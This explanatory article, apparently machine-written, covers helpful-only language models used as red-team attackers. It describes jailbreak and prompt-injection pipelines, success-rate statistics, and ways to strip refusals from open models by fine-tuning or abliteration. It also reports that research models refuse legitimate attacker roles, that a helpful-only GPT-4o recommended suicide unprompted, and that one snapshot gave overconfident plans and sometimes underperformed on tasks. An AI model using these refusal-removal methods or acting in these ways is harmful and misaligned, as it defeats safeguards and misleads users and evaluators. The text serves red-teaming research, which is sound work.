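# Helpful-Only Language Models as Attackers in Red Teaming

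## What an attacker model does and how its success is counted

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it means writing messages that might lead the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon or leaking a user's private data. People did this work first and still do, but they are expensive, and *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) notes that crowdsourced attacks often follow a template and add little coverage. Developers therefore give much of the job to a second language model, the attacker. Most language models have learned to decline harmful requests, and a request to attack another model looks like one, so some teams use a helpful-only model, which its developers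 trained to follow instructions, with little or no training in refusing.

### Attacker, target and judge

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test as a pipeline with three roles. The attacker takes a harmful goal and writes a message, the target model answers it, and a judge compares the answer with the goal and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be another language model, a smaller classifier, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or a person.

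The attacker, target and judge each receive different information. In GOAT, a system that Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) built at Meta and described in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, the attacker starts with the goal, descriptions of seven tactics and an instruction to reason before each message. Throughout the conversation, it has access to all earlier messages and its own earlier reasoning. The target receives only the attacker's finished messages, which appear to come from an ordinary user, and its own replies. After the conversation ends, the judge receives the original goal with one reply at a time.

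Other set-ups also give the attacker feedback from a judge. In the attacks in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a judge comments on the target's replies, and its comments are added to the attacker's context. A separate judge, which takes no part in the attack, scores the replies afterwards. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge for both jobs. The judge grades each reply as no violation, a violation or a severe violation. The attacker sees the grade before planning its next message, and the run counts as a success if any reply is graded a severe violation. Using one judge is simpler, but an attacker guided by the judge that scores it may end up exploiting that judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

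GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained against its own models, has unusually broad access to its target. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), it can query the target a limited number of times before it submits an attack. It sometimes receives a record of everything the target did in response, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. But it can usually change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files.

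### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of the desired responses or rewarding it for producing them. For years, models trained this way mostly either complied or declined. OpenAI moved away from this approach with GPT-5 in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help, including indirect help. A model trained with this reward may answer part of a dangerous question but leave out the actionable detail, so a reply without an apology no longer reliably indicates that the attack worked.

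A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. In testing, the target's system prompt is part of the target, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the target's configuration settings, along with temperature, which controls how random the output is. When Rahman and colleagues added a single protective system prompt to their targets, a strong existing attack's average success rate fell from 0.896 to 0.608. The attacker also has a system prompt, which usually contains its red-team instructions, the text that gives it a role, a goal and a set of tactics.

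A jailbreak is a message or conversation that gets a model to give content its training taught it to refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task as a search: given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

The prompt can be any length. Attacker models typically reword the request, wrap it in fiction or make it indirectly. The definition relies only on the judge's verdict and includes no independent notion of harm.

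In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker's text makes a model follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The resulting action may be harmless in itself; forwarding an email is normally fine, but not when the instruction came from a stranger's web page. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the user writes a message to override the system prompt or the developer, and indirect when the instructions are in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads while working. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to social engineering, which means talking people into things they should not do. One defence is to train models to give the system prompt and the developer priority over the user, and the user priority over anything a tool returns.

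All of these attacks can be written in plain language and sent through the same interface that ordinary users have. Another family of attacks uses the target's internals to search for strings of tokens. The best known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), attaches a string to a harmful request and alters it step by step, using gradients computed from the target's weights, to make a chosen opening more likely in the reply. When Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared attack methods for *HarmBench*, GCG took about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce one test case against a model with 7 billion parameters. The strings tend to be gibberish, and filters that flag improbable text commonly catch them, according to Purpura and colleagues. Some strings found on open models have also worked on closed ones, however. GOAT, by contrast, needed no weights and at most five messages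 per conversation. A helpful-only attacker normally works as GOAT does, by writing messages that a person could have written.

### Fixed lists of harmful goals

For a while, each research group chose its own attack targets and scoring. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attack methods. Two fixed lists of targets from 2024 have since become common reference points.

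HarmBench, the larger benchmark, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. The behaviours were written by hand, based on the usage policies of four AI companies, and cover seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. A hundred of the text behaviours come with background material that the request refers to, which makes them harder to answer with a search engine. In a small check, ten minutes of searching turned up answers to none of 20 such requests, but to half of those from an older list called AdvBench. An attack counts as successful if the target performs the behaviour or clearly tries to. Malicious code that does not run can still count, since the aim is to measure the target's safeguards separately from its skill. The exception is copyright, where the target must reproduce the protected text.

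JailbreakBench is shorter, with 100 behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. About 55% of the behaviours were new, and the rest came from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. The benchmark pairs each behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that illegally used charitable donations. A target that refuses both has probably learned to react to keywords, so a low attack success rate would make it look better than it is.

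Neither list settles what harm is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six ways to define it across 76 red-teaming studies, and judges make mistakes whichever one is used.

### From one attempt to many

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals on which the judge records a success. If an attacker gets a harmful answer on 40 of JailbreakBench's 100 goals, the ASR is 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading, because the rate measures the share of goals met, not the share of individual attacks that worked.

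Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker may fail on a goal once and succeed the next time. Testers therefore often allow several attempts. ASR@k is the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate. When Pavlova and colleagues gave GOAT ten conversations per JailbreakBench goal, its ASR@10 was 97% against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, both pre-2025 models.

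An attempt can include more than one message. Ten GOAT conversations of up to five turns each can produce as many as 50 replies, and a violation in any of them counts. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) uses separate symbols for the number of turns in a conversation and the number of attempts, and by default scores only the final reply. Panfilov and colleagues count each step of an attack, up to 25, even though later steps build on earlier ones. The same k can therefore represent rather different amounts of effort in different papers.

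For independent attempts the arithmetic is short. Suppose each conversation has a 30% chance of success. It fails with probability 0.7, ten in a row fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.028, and so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. In general, with a chance p per attempt,

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Even a weak attack looks strong if k, the number of attempts, is large enough. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison that reported an ASR of 89% for one method and 31% for GCG. The first method had 392 attempts at each goal, while GCG had one. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time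 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula also works only if the attempts differ. If the attack text is fixed and the target always picks its most likely next token, a hundred attempts will all get the same reply. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports running into this problem and repeating the whole experiment with the target at a higher temperature. It recommends that testers check how many distinct replies they got. An attacker that learns from its failures should do better than the formula predicts, since its tenth attempt should be better than its first.

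ASR@1 doesn't show how an attacker's chance of success varies between goals. An ASR@1 of 30% could mean that every goal has a 30% chance of success per attempt, or that half the goals have a 60% chance and the other half have none.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 30% | Half at 60%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

More attempts keep raising ASR@k on the first list but soon stop helping on the second, where the easy goals have all been achieved and more attempts don't achieve the rest. Putting the average p into the formula always overstates ASR@k when difficulty varies and k is more than 1, because each extra attempt adds less to the chance of achieving a goal when that chance is already high.

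Real lists are less tidy than this, but their prompts do vary in difficulty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attacks on several commercial models and one open model, using 159 HarmBench prompts. The formula held for each prompt. For most models, the average success rate over all prompts rose far more slowly, because a few prompts with tiny chances of success accounted for most of the remaining failures at high k. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where attacks succeeded on every prompt within the budget, leaving no hard prompts to slow the average.

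Feng and colleagues use this spread to make forecasts. They assume that per-attempt chances across goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the success rate is then approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means many nearly impossible goals and a slow climb. From 100 attempts per goal they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Rankings can change along the way: against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that made random changes to the text of the request had a lower ASR@1 than a competitor but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The Beta model does have a blind spot. It predicts that every goal falls eventually, so it cannot represent the second list in the table, where half of them never do.

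### When the attacker refuses

If attacks toward a goal never succeed, the target may be withstanding everything the attacker tries, or the attacker may not be trying. Rahman and colleagues note that most models with safety training refuse the attacker's role, and Chao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B often refused even to act as judge. A simple automated loop continues when the attacker refuses. It sends the refusal to the target as if it were a user's message, the target replies with something harmless, and the judge records a failed attack.

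An attacker that refuses some goals could produce the results in the right-hand column of the table. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding against the target, whatever the goal, but the attacker always refuses half of the goals. The tester would measure an ASR@1 of 30% and an ASR@10 of 50%, while a willing attacker of the same skill would score 60% and nearly 100%. More attempts don't help with the refused goals, so the results on those goals reflect the attacker's training and provide no information about the target.

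## How a helpful-only model is trained

The refusals that spoil an attack come mainly from one part of a model's training data. Developers train a helpful-only model much like an ordinary chatbot, but leave out most or all of that part.

### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The model has picked up facts, writing styles and a lot of bad advice from that text, but it only continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

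The developer then usually fine-tunes the model on examples of instructions with good answers, adjusting the weights to make those answers more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly different start at Anthropic. The researchers took a model that already behaved as if sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant came before every user message, and went straight to training it on human feedback.

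To collect the feedback, Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers chat with models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, a worker saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation with it. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In a check, workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of the comparisons, so the data is fairly noisy.

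A second model, the preference model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores of two answers, A and B, translate into a probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for an answer that leads by one point and 88% for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the preference model's weights so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

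The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues used about 137,000 prompts from their crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written. The reward for each answer was

total reward = r − λ · D(current model ‖ starting model),

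where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those it started with. The penalty discourages the assistant from drifting into strange text that happens to exploit the preference model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001. Since D was typically below 100, the penalty usually came to less than a tenth of a point, and the score r decided nearly everything. What kind of assistant comes out therefore depends heavily on which comparisons went into the preference model.

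### Leaving out the harmlessness data

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which let the researchers explore how badly the model could behave. Harmlessness training must therefore treat the reply they rejected as the better one. Over three rounds, the workers produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

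The researchers trained some assistants on both sets and others on helpfulness alone. The second kind, now called a helpful-only model, was far easier to red-team. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at telling which of two replies was less harmful, which suggests why. It tended to give the more harmful reply the higher score, presumably because a plan for the robbery answers the request and a refusal doesn't. An assistant trained on those scores loses reward whenever it refuses. So leaving out the harmlessness data not only fails to teach refusal but can discourage it, at least if some of the training prompts ask for something harmful.

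Preference models trained only on harmlessness data did worse than chance on helpfulness, and earlier in the project many assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how easy refusal is to learn. A model can score very well on provocative prompts just by recognising them and giving a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", while being helpful is much harder. This may also be why models trained to refuse harmful requests refuse tasks their designers didn't have in mind, such as writing test attacks on another model.

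The assistants in this study were a comparison group. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used a helpful-only model to help train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They needed harmful answers to correct, so they trained a model on helpfulness comparisons alone and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to draw out bad behaviour. In their example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app (which the researchers made up). They then prompted the same model to explain what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite it. The model replied that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revised answer advised against it.

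The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on revised answers like this one. For reinforcement learning, another model compared pairs of answers against a short list of written principles, the "constitution" of the title. Its choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

In the wifi example, the helpful-only model could evidently identify what was wrong with its first answer, but it hadn't been trained to act on that knowledge without being asked. An attacker model needs a similar combination, because it has to anticipate the target's objections without raising them itself. In both papers, though, the helpful-only model was the target of the attacks, and most of the attackers were crowdworkers.

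*Constitutional AI* also shows that the measured gap in harmlessness between helpful-only assistants and those trained on both sets depends on how replies are graded. The researchers told the workers comparing replies to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless ones, and they give this as the reason the gap was not larger.

Harmlessness data now takes other forms and can enter training at more than one stage. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about a written refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on benign and harmful queries to help the model better distinguish the two. xAI also uses the model to apply adversarial attacks for this training. To make a helpful-only version of such a model, a developer would have to leave out both the policy examples and the rewards for refusing, and would probably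 reward answering instead.

### Meta's attacker and its borderline examples

The fullest published description of a helpful-only attacker's training data is a few sentences about the attacker in GOAT. Pavlova and colleagues describe this attacker as a generic helpful-only model. Its training data included general helpfulness examples and many examples on the border between harmless and harmful content, for which the desired response was always the helpful one, "regardless of safety compliance". The training data included no red-teaming examples. The description doesn't give the number of examples or name the underlying model.

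Borderline requests might include a question about how burglars choose houses, a threatening speech for a film villain or a fake phishing email for staff training. A cautious model may refuse any of these, although each has a good answer. Examples like these fill a gap in general helpfulness data. People asking for help with essays and spreadsheets rarely ask for anything dangerous, so a model trained only on their requests has to extrapolate when it gets a dangerous one. The worse-than-chance preference models suggest that it would lean towards complying, but a reward can only shape behaviour on prompts used in training.

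Relying on extrapolation is also risky because web text now contains many chatbot conversations, including refusals. A pretrained model can learn from them that an assistant declines certain questions, and it may still decline them after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, even though nobody trained it to refuse. Borderline examples with helpful answers help counter this tendency where it is most likely to appear.

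These examples also resemble the attacker's own task. A message that wraps a request in fiction is seldom harmful in itself, but the instructions for writing it name a harmful goal and list ways of getting around another model's rules. A model that has answered thousands of alarming but answerable requests is more likely to follow those instructions than one that has learned to refuse when it sees alarming words. It is hard to say how much of GOAT's compliance came from these examples and how much came from the absence of refusal training.

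Pavlova and colleagues add that any safety concepts the model learned were "indirect", because its training concentrated on helpfulness. This probably means that the developers didn't set out to teach it a safety policy or reward it for declining. It still learned a lot about harm from its pretraining text, which includes laws, news reports and arguments about what chatbots should say, and from the borderline examples, which show which topics people treat as sensitive. The helpful-only models at Anthropic had an even more direct source, because all of the assistants in the first Bai study started from the model that imitated a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This knowledge is useful to an attacker, which needs some idea of what a refusal looks like and why a target might give one in order to tell that an attempt has failed and choose a better approach.

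GOAT's attacker was deliberately trained without red-teaming examples. It gets all its tactics from its system prompt, so testers can add a tactic without retraining and can use a different model as the attacker. Pavlova and colleagues recommend a model that has little or no safety training and keeps track of long conversations well.

### Raw models and malicious models

A raw pretrained model also has no refusal training, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions. An attacker has to take on a role, pursue a goal over several messages and keep its private reasoning out of what it sends to the target. Given a goal and a list of tactics, a raw model might continue the text as a research article about chatbot security, because such lists appear in articles like that. The helpful-only model keeps the part of the training that uses human preferences. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues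 cite their earlier finding that this training significantly improves a model's ability to follow instructions.

The other extreme is a model whose training rewards harm, for example by fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code as if these were good answers. Researchers have found that such training can make the model behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A helpful-only model, by contrast, should produce harmful output only when the instruction calls for it. If a user asks for a soup recipe, it should give a normal one, and if a user asks it to criticise a dangerous answer, it should do that as well.

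The term "helpful-only" describes the developer's aim, and training a model to comply can change more than its refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not brought it up. The company used this version for internal evaluations. The researchers thought the behavior was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training, and fine-tuning the model on harmless human data made the problem worse. The result concerns one older model, and the paper presents it as a preliminary study.

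The danger is smaller in red teaming than in a product, because the attacker's messages go to another model. An attacker with odd habits can still drift from its goal or insert harmful material that nobody asked for, so testers would benefit from reading some of its conversations before trusting its results.

### Helpful-only versions inside the laboratories

Laboratories rarely publish much about these models, but documents from 2025 and 2026 show that at least OpenAI and Anthropic keep them for internal work. In one experiment at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues prompted "an internal helpful-only model" with fixed weights to attack a target from the GPT-5 series. Meta used its model the same way in GOAT.

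Anthropic has disclosed more, mostly about a different use of helpful-only models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that different versions of a model exist during training, including a helpful-only one without any safeguards. Elsewhere it describes a helpful-only snapshot with its harmlessness safeguards "removed" and a helpful-only variant with "reduced harmlessness training". These three descriptions differ slightly in meaning, though they may all refer loosely to one procedure. A model that never had harmlessness training, one that had less of it and one that had it removed afterwards may well behave differently from one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, refers to several helpful-only snapshots, so a model doesn't necessarily have a single helpful-only version.

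The word "safeguards" also causes some confusion here. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights but differ in the extra protections around the model, such as classifiers that block certain requests. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, yet in a test of coding tasks without these protections, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests because of its training. Mythos 5.1 is therefore not a helpful-only model, even though Anthropic limits access to vetted users and relaxes some of the protections for them.

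Anthropic uses helpful-only versions of its models mainly to find out what the models can do. If a model declines a question about virology, it gets no credit for an answer it may well know, so the test makes it look less dangerous than it is. An attacker that refuses its goals causes the same problem, except that here the refusal hides the ability of the model under test. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot in several of its tests on biological and chemical weapons. These included red teaming, in which human experts probed the model for help with a weapon, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves what people can achieve. Participants generally had access to the snapshot with web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Anthropic ran a separate set of automated tests, on designing new biological sequences, on the final model.

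In another example, Anthropic puts a helpful-only version in a simulated set of social media platforms and tells it to run an influence campaign lasting several weeks, either to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame divisions between groups. The simulation bans accounts and limits how fast they can post, so the model has to adapt. At the highest difficulty, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two tasks, up from 24 and 23.5 for the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and Claude played the people in the simulation. Anthropic reported that in an earlier test of Claude Opus 5, the fully trained model refused the tasks, and the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself. The refusals alone would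 have shown little about whether Opus 5 could run one.

Scores from a helpful-only version don't transfer perfectly to the model the public uses. The red teamers found that the snapshot of Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and told them practical obstacles were no problem, then readily reversed its position when they challenged it. Anthropic also saw some of these faults in the final model, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. An attacker with the same tendency could overrate a failing approach, which is one reason to have a separate judge score its attempts.

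These versions don't comply with every request either. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, and that Mythos 5 had shown similar behaviour. The company doesn't think this significantly affects its conclusions about biological risk. When the model is used as an attacker, even a few refusals matter if they fall on the same goals each time. A tester can check for this by counting refusals in the attacker's messages for each goal before calculating a success rate.

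Access to helpful-only models is limited. According to the September card, internal and external experts took part in the weapons tests, and a group of Anthropic's science fellows joined the red teaming for the first time. Outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. After its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic set requirements that partners must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. Those models may or may not include helpful-only versions. Researchers outside these arrangements have to look elsewhere for an attacker model that won't refuse, often starting from a model whose weights anyone can download.

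## Other ways to obtain an attacker that does not refuse

For ATTCK-R, published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues tried instruction-tuned models as attackers. Most refused, even though the instructions openly described the task as red teaming. Only the Qwen-3 family, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied consistently across the goals in JailbreakBench.

### Refusals and empty attacks

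Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in late 2024, did badly as an attacker. Rahman and colleagues gave it 100 harmful goals and counted how often it produced a usable attack message instead of refusing or breaking off. It succeeded for 16%, 21% and 17% of the goals against three much smaller targets. The rates varied little between targets, which suggests that the attacker's own training was the obstacle. Most of the conversations it did complete were weak.

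Llama failed in two ways. Sometimes it refused openly. ATTCK-R requires each of the attacker's outputs to contain a list of tactics, a plan, the reasoning behind it and the next message, in a fixed format. When the goal was a defamatory article about a US president, Llama instead wrote a paragraph explaining why it would not help. The program could not find the fields it needed, so the attack stopped. This could happen on any turn.

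At other times Llama filled in every field correctly but wrote a message that was not an attack. The two models then had a long, harmless exchange. This failure is harder to notice because the log has the right length and format.

The researchers say that a program could deal with open refusals by enforcing the format. That may turn some refusals into empty attacks, since a model that has to fill in a field can fill it with something harmless. Extensive work on the prompts made empty attacks less common, but Llama was still not usable on the whole benchmark.

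### Open models with little safety training

The simplest option is to pick a model that already refuses little. According to Panfilov and colleagues, earlier studies typically used Vicuna 13B or Mixtral 8x7B, two models from 2023 with minimal safety tuning. Anyone can download them and use them unmodified, but they are weak by later standards. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Vicuna scored about 27% and Mixtral about 42%, while Qwen2.5 72B, from 2024, scored 63%. Stronger models tend to make better attackers, so a tester who uses a weak one may miss many vulnerabilities.

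Qwen models have been a popular way to avoid this trade-off. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. Under the same training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to write an attack 25.27% of the time, while Qwen models of three sizes refused less than 0.11%. The paper attributes Llama's refusals to its strong safety training, which carried over into the attacker's role because both roles shared weights.

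A model may not cooperate as an attacker, though, even if others in its family do. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) used four unmodified reasoning models as attackers, set up only with a system prompt. Qwen3 235B, a much larger relative of the models that worked in ATTCK-R, often confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak by steering the conversation towards safe topics. It also tended to tell the target which persuasive tactics it was about to use, despite instructions not to. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini mostly followed their instructions, so a tester can sometimes get a capable attacker without modifying a model or persuading it to cooperate.

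Rahman and colleagues object that reproducible red teaming now depends on whether a compliant model is available. The next version of that model may be less compliant. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the older and newer release in each of five pairs of open models on 972 harmful requests. In the two Qwen pairs and the Mistral Small pair, the newer model refused 13 to 18 percentage points more of the requests. Refusal rates barely changed in the Gemma and OLMo pairs. The requests asked directly for harmful content, so these results are only indirect evidence of whether a model would refuse to act as an attacker.

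### Unlocking by fine-tuning

If the best available open model refuses, a tester can train the refusals away. Panfilov and colleagues did this to 22 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, to compare their skill as attackers without refusals getting in the way. They briefly trained each model further, in most cases on the same 1,513 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, far fewer than the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 study. One machine with eight data-centre GPUs was enough for all the models. Other researchers had already found that safety training is rather shallow and that a small amount of further training can undo it.

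The researchers then repeated three standard tests. The table shows percentage scores for six of the models, all released by early 2025, before and after unlocking.

| Model | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63 → 62 | 93 → 90 | 75 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45 → 46 | 80 → 75 | 61 → 43 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 57 → 56 | 90 → 87 | 66 → 51 |
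| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 → 59 | 91 → 93 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 → 40 | 76 → 71 | 50 → 42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 27 → 25 | 29 → 29 | 28 → 24 |

The models kept almost all of their knowledge. Their MMLU-Pro scores changed by at most 4 points, and by no more than 2 for 19 of the 22 models. Their ability to follow instructions suffered more. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise requests about the form of its answer, fell for 20 models, by as much as 18 points. The average drop across all 22 was about 7 points. An attacker depends heavily on this ability. Panfilov and colleagues counted an attempt as failed if the attacker's output did not fit the template, so some of the damage probably shows up in their attack results. Llama 3.3 70B, which mostly refused in ATTCK-R, lost almost nothing.

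As a side effect of unlocking, many models carried out the harmful goal in the attacker's instructions themselves. For example, a model told to get another model to explain how to make a weapon would begin explaining it itself. The researchers reduced this problem with extra training on ordinary instructions. Larger models were easier to unlock than smaller ones, and models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters often became incoherent or repetitive.

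Fine-tuning can do far more damage than this. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) tested another form of fine-tuning on six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of them reasoning models. The models lost an average of 13.4% of their original scores across seven tests of general ability. Llama 3.1 8B fell 49 points on IFEval, from 79.9 to 30.9, compared with 8 points in the earlier study. The two studies used different data and settings, and Halloran's method came from research on hiding a few harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset, which is not an obvious way to make a good attacker. The amount of ability a model loses when it is unlocked therefore depends a lot on how the tester does it.

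Halloran also used the models as attackers against two targets, with up to 20 tries at each of 200 HarmBench goals. In six of the 12 attacker-target pairings, the fine-tuned attacker did worse than the original model. For example, fine-tuning one of the reasoning models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had retrained, cut its refusals of harmful requests from 45.4% to 21.7%, but its success rate against the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64.6% to 35.2%.

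Rahman and colleagues considered unlocking some of the models that refused but decided against it, partly because they lacked time and resources and partly because they thought this work belongs in controlled settings with restricted access. An unlocked model will answer dangerous questions from anyone who can use it, so a tester who makes one also has to keep it secure.

### Removing the refusal direction

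Another way to stop an open model from refusing is to edit its weights directly. Each layer of a model represents text as a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, researchers found that in many chat models, the representations of refused requests differ from those of harmless ones mainly along a single direction in that space. Editing the weights so that the layers add nothing along this direction mostly stops the model from refusing. This edit is the "abliteration" in the title of Young's paper.

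The edit tends to do less damage than fine-tuning, probably because it teaches the model nothing new. When Halloran applied it to the same six models, they lost 2.2% of their general ability on average, against 13.4% for fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B followed instructions as well as before. In all 12 pairings, the edited model was a better attacker than the original. The edit removed more refusals than fine-tuning in three models and fewer in the other three.

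Abliteration also takes little computing time. An earlier study of models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), found that public tools took between about two minutes and just under two hours per model on a data-centre graphics processor. The effect on school mathematics scores varied by tool and model, from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81.

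Those models are now old. Young's 2026 study includes newer ones and compares four ways of editing each. The table gives the share of the 972 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model | Original | Least successful edit | Most successful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |

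An edit can fail completely on a model whose refusals another edit removes almost entirely. Young found no general rule that newer models resist better than older ones. Most of these figures come from one run each, and when Young repeated the procedure on two smaller models, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 points, so modest differences between methods mean little. Across 42 edited models, the average benchmark score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But an additional variant, meant to correct for a technical feature of some models, lowered Gemma 4's score on a coding test by 53 points.

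Testers may not need to edit a model themselves, because other people publish models they have already edited. Some of these refused less than the models Young edited, and their ability scores stayed within a point of the original model's. Developers may eventually make models harder to edit. Young cites a defence that trains models to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the text. Editing reduced refusals by at most 10% in models with this defence, compared with 70–80% in models without it.

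A low refusal rate can also make an edited model look more capable than it is. When the main group of edited models did not refuse, a classifier found harmful content in only about three quarters of their answers. In another experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. A tester should likewise expect editing to make an attacker more compliant but hardly more skilled.

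### Persuading a refusal-trained model

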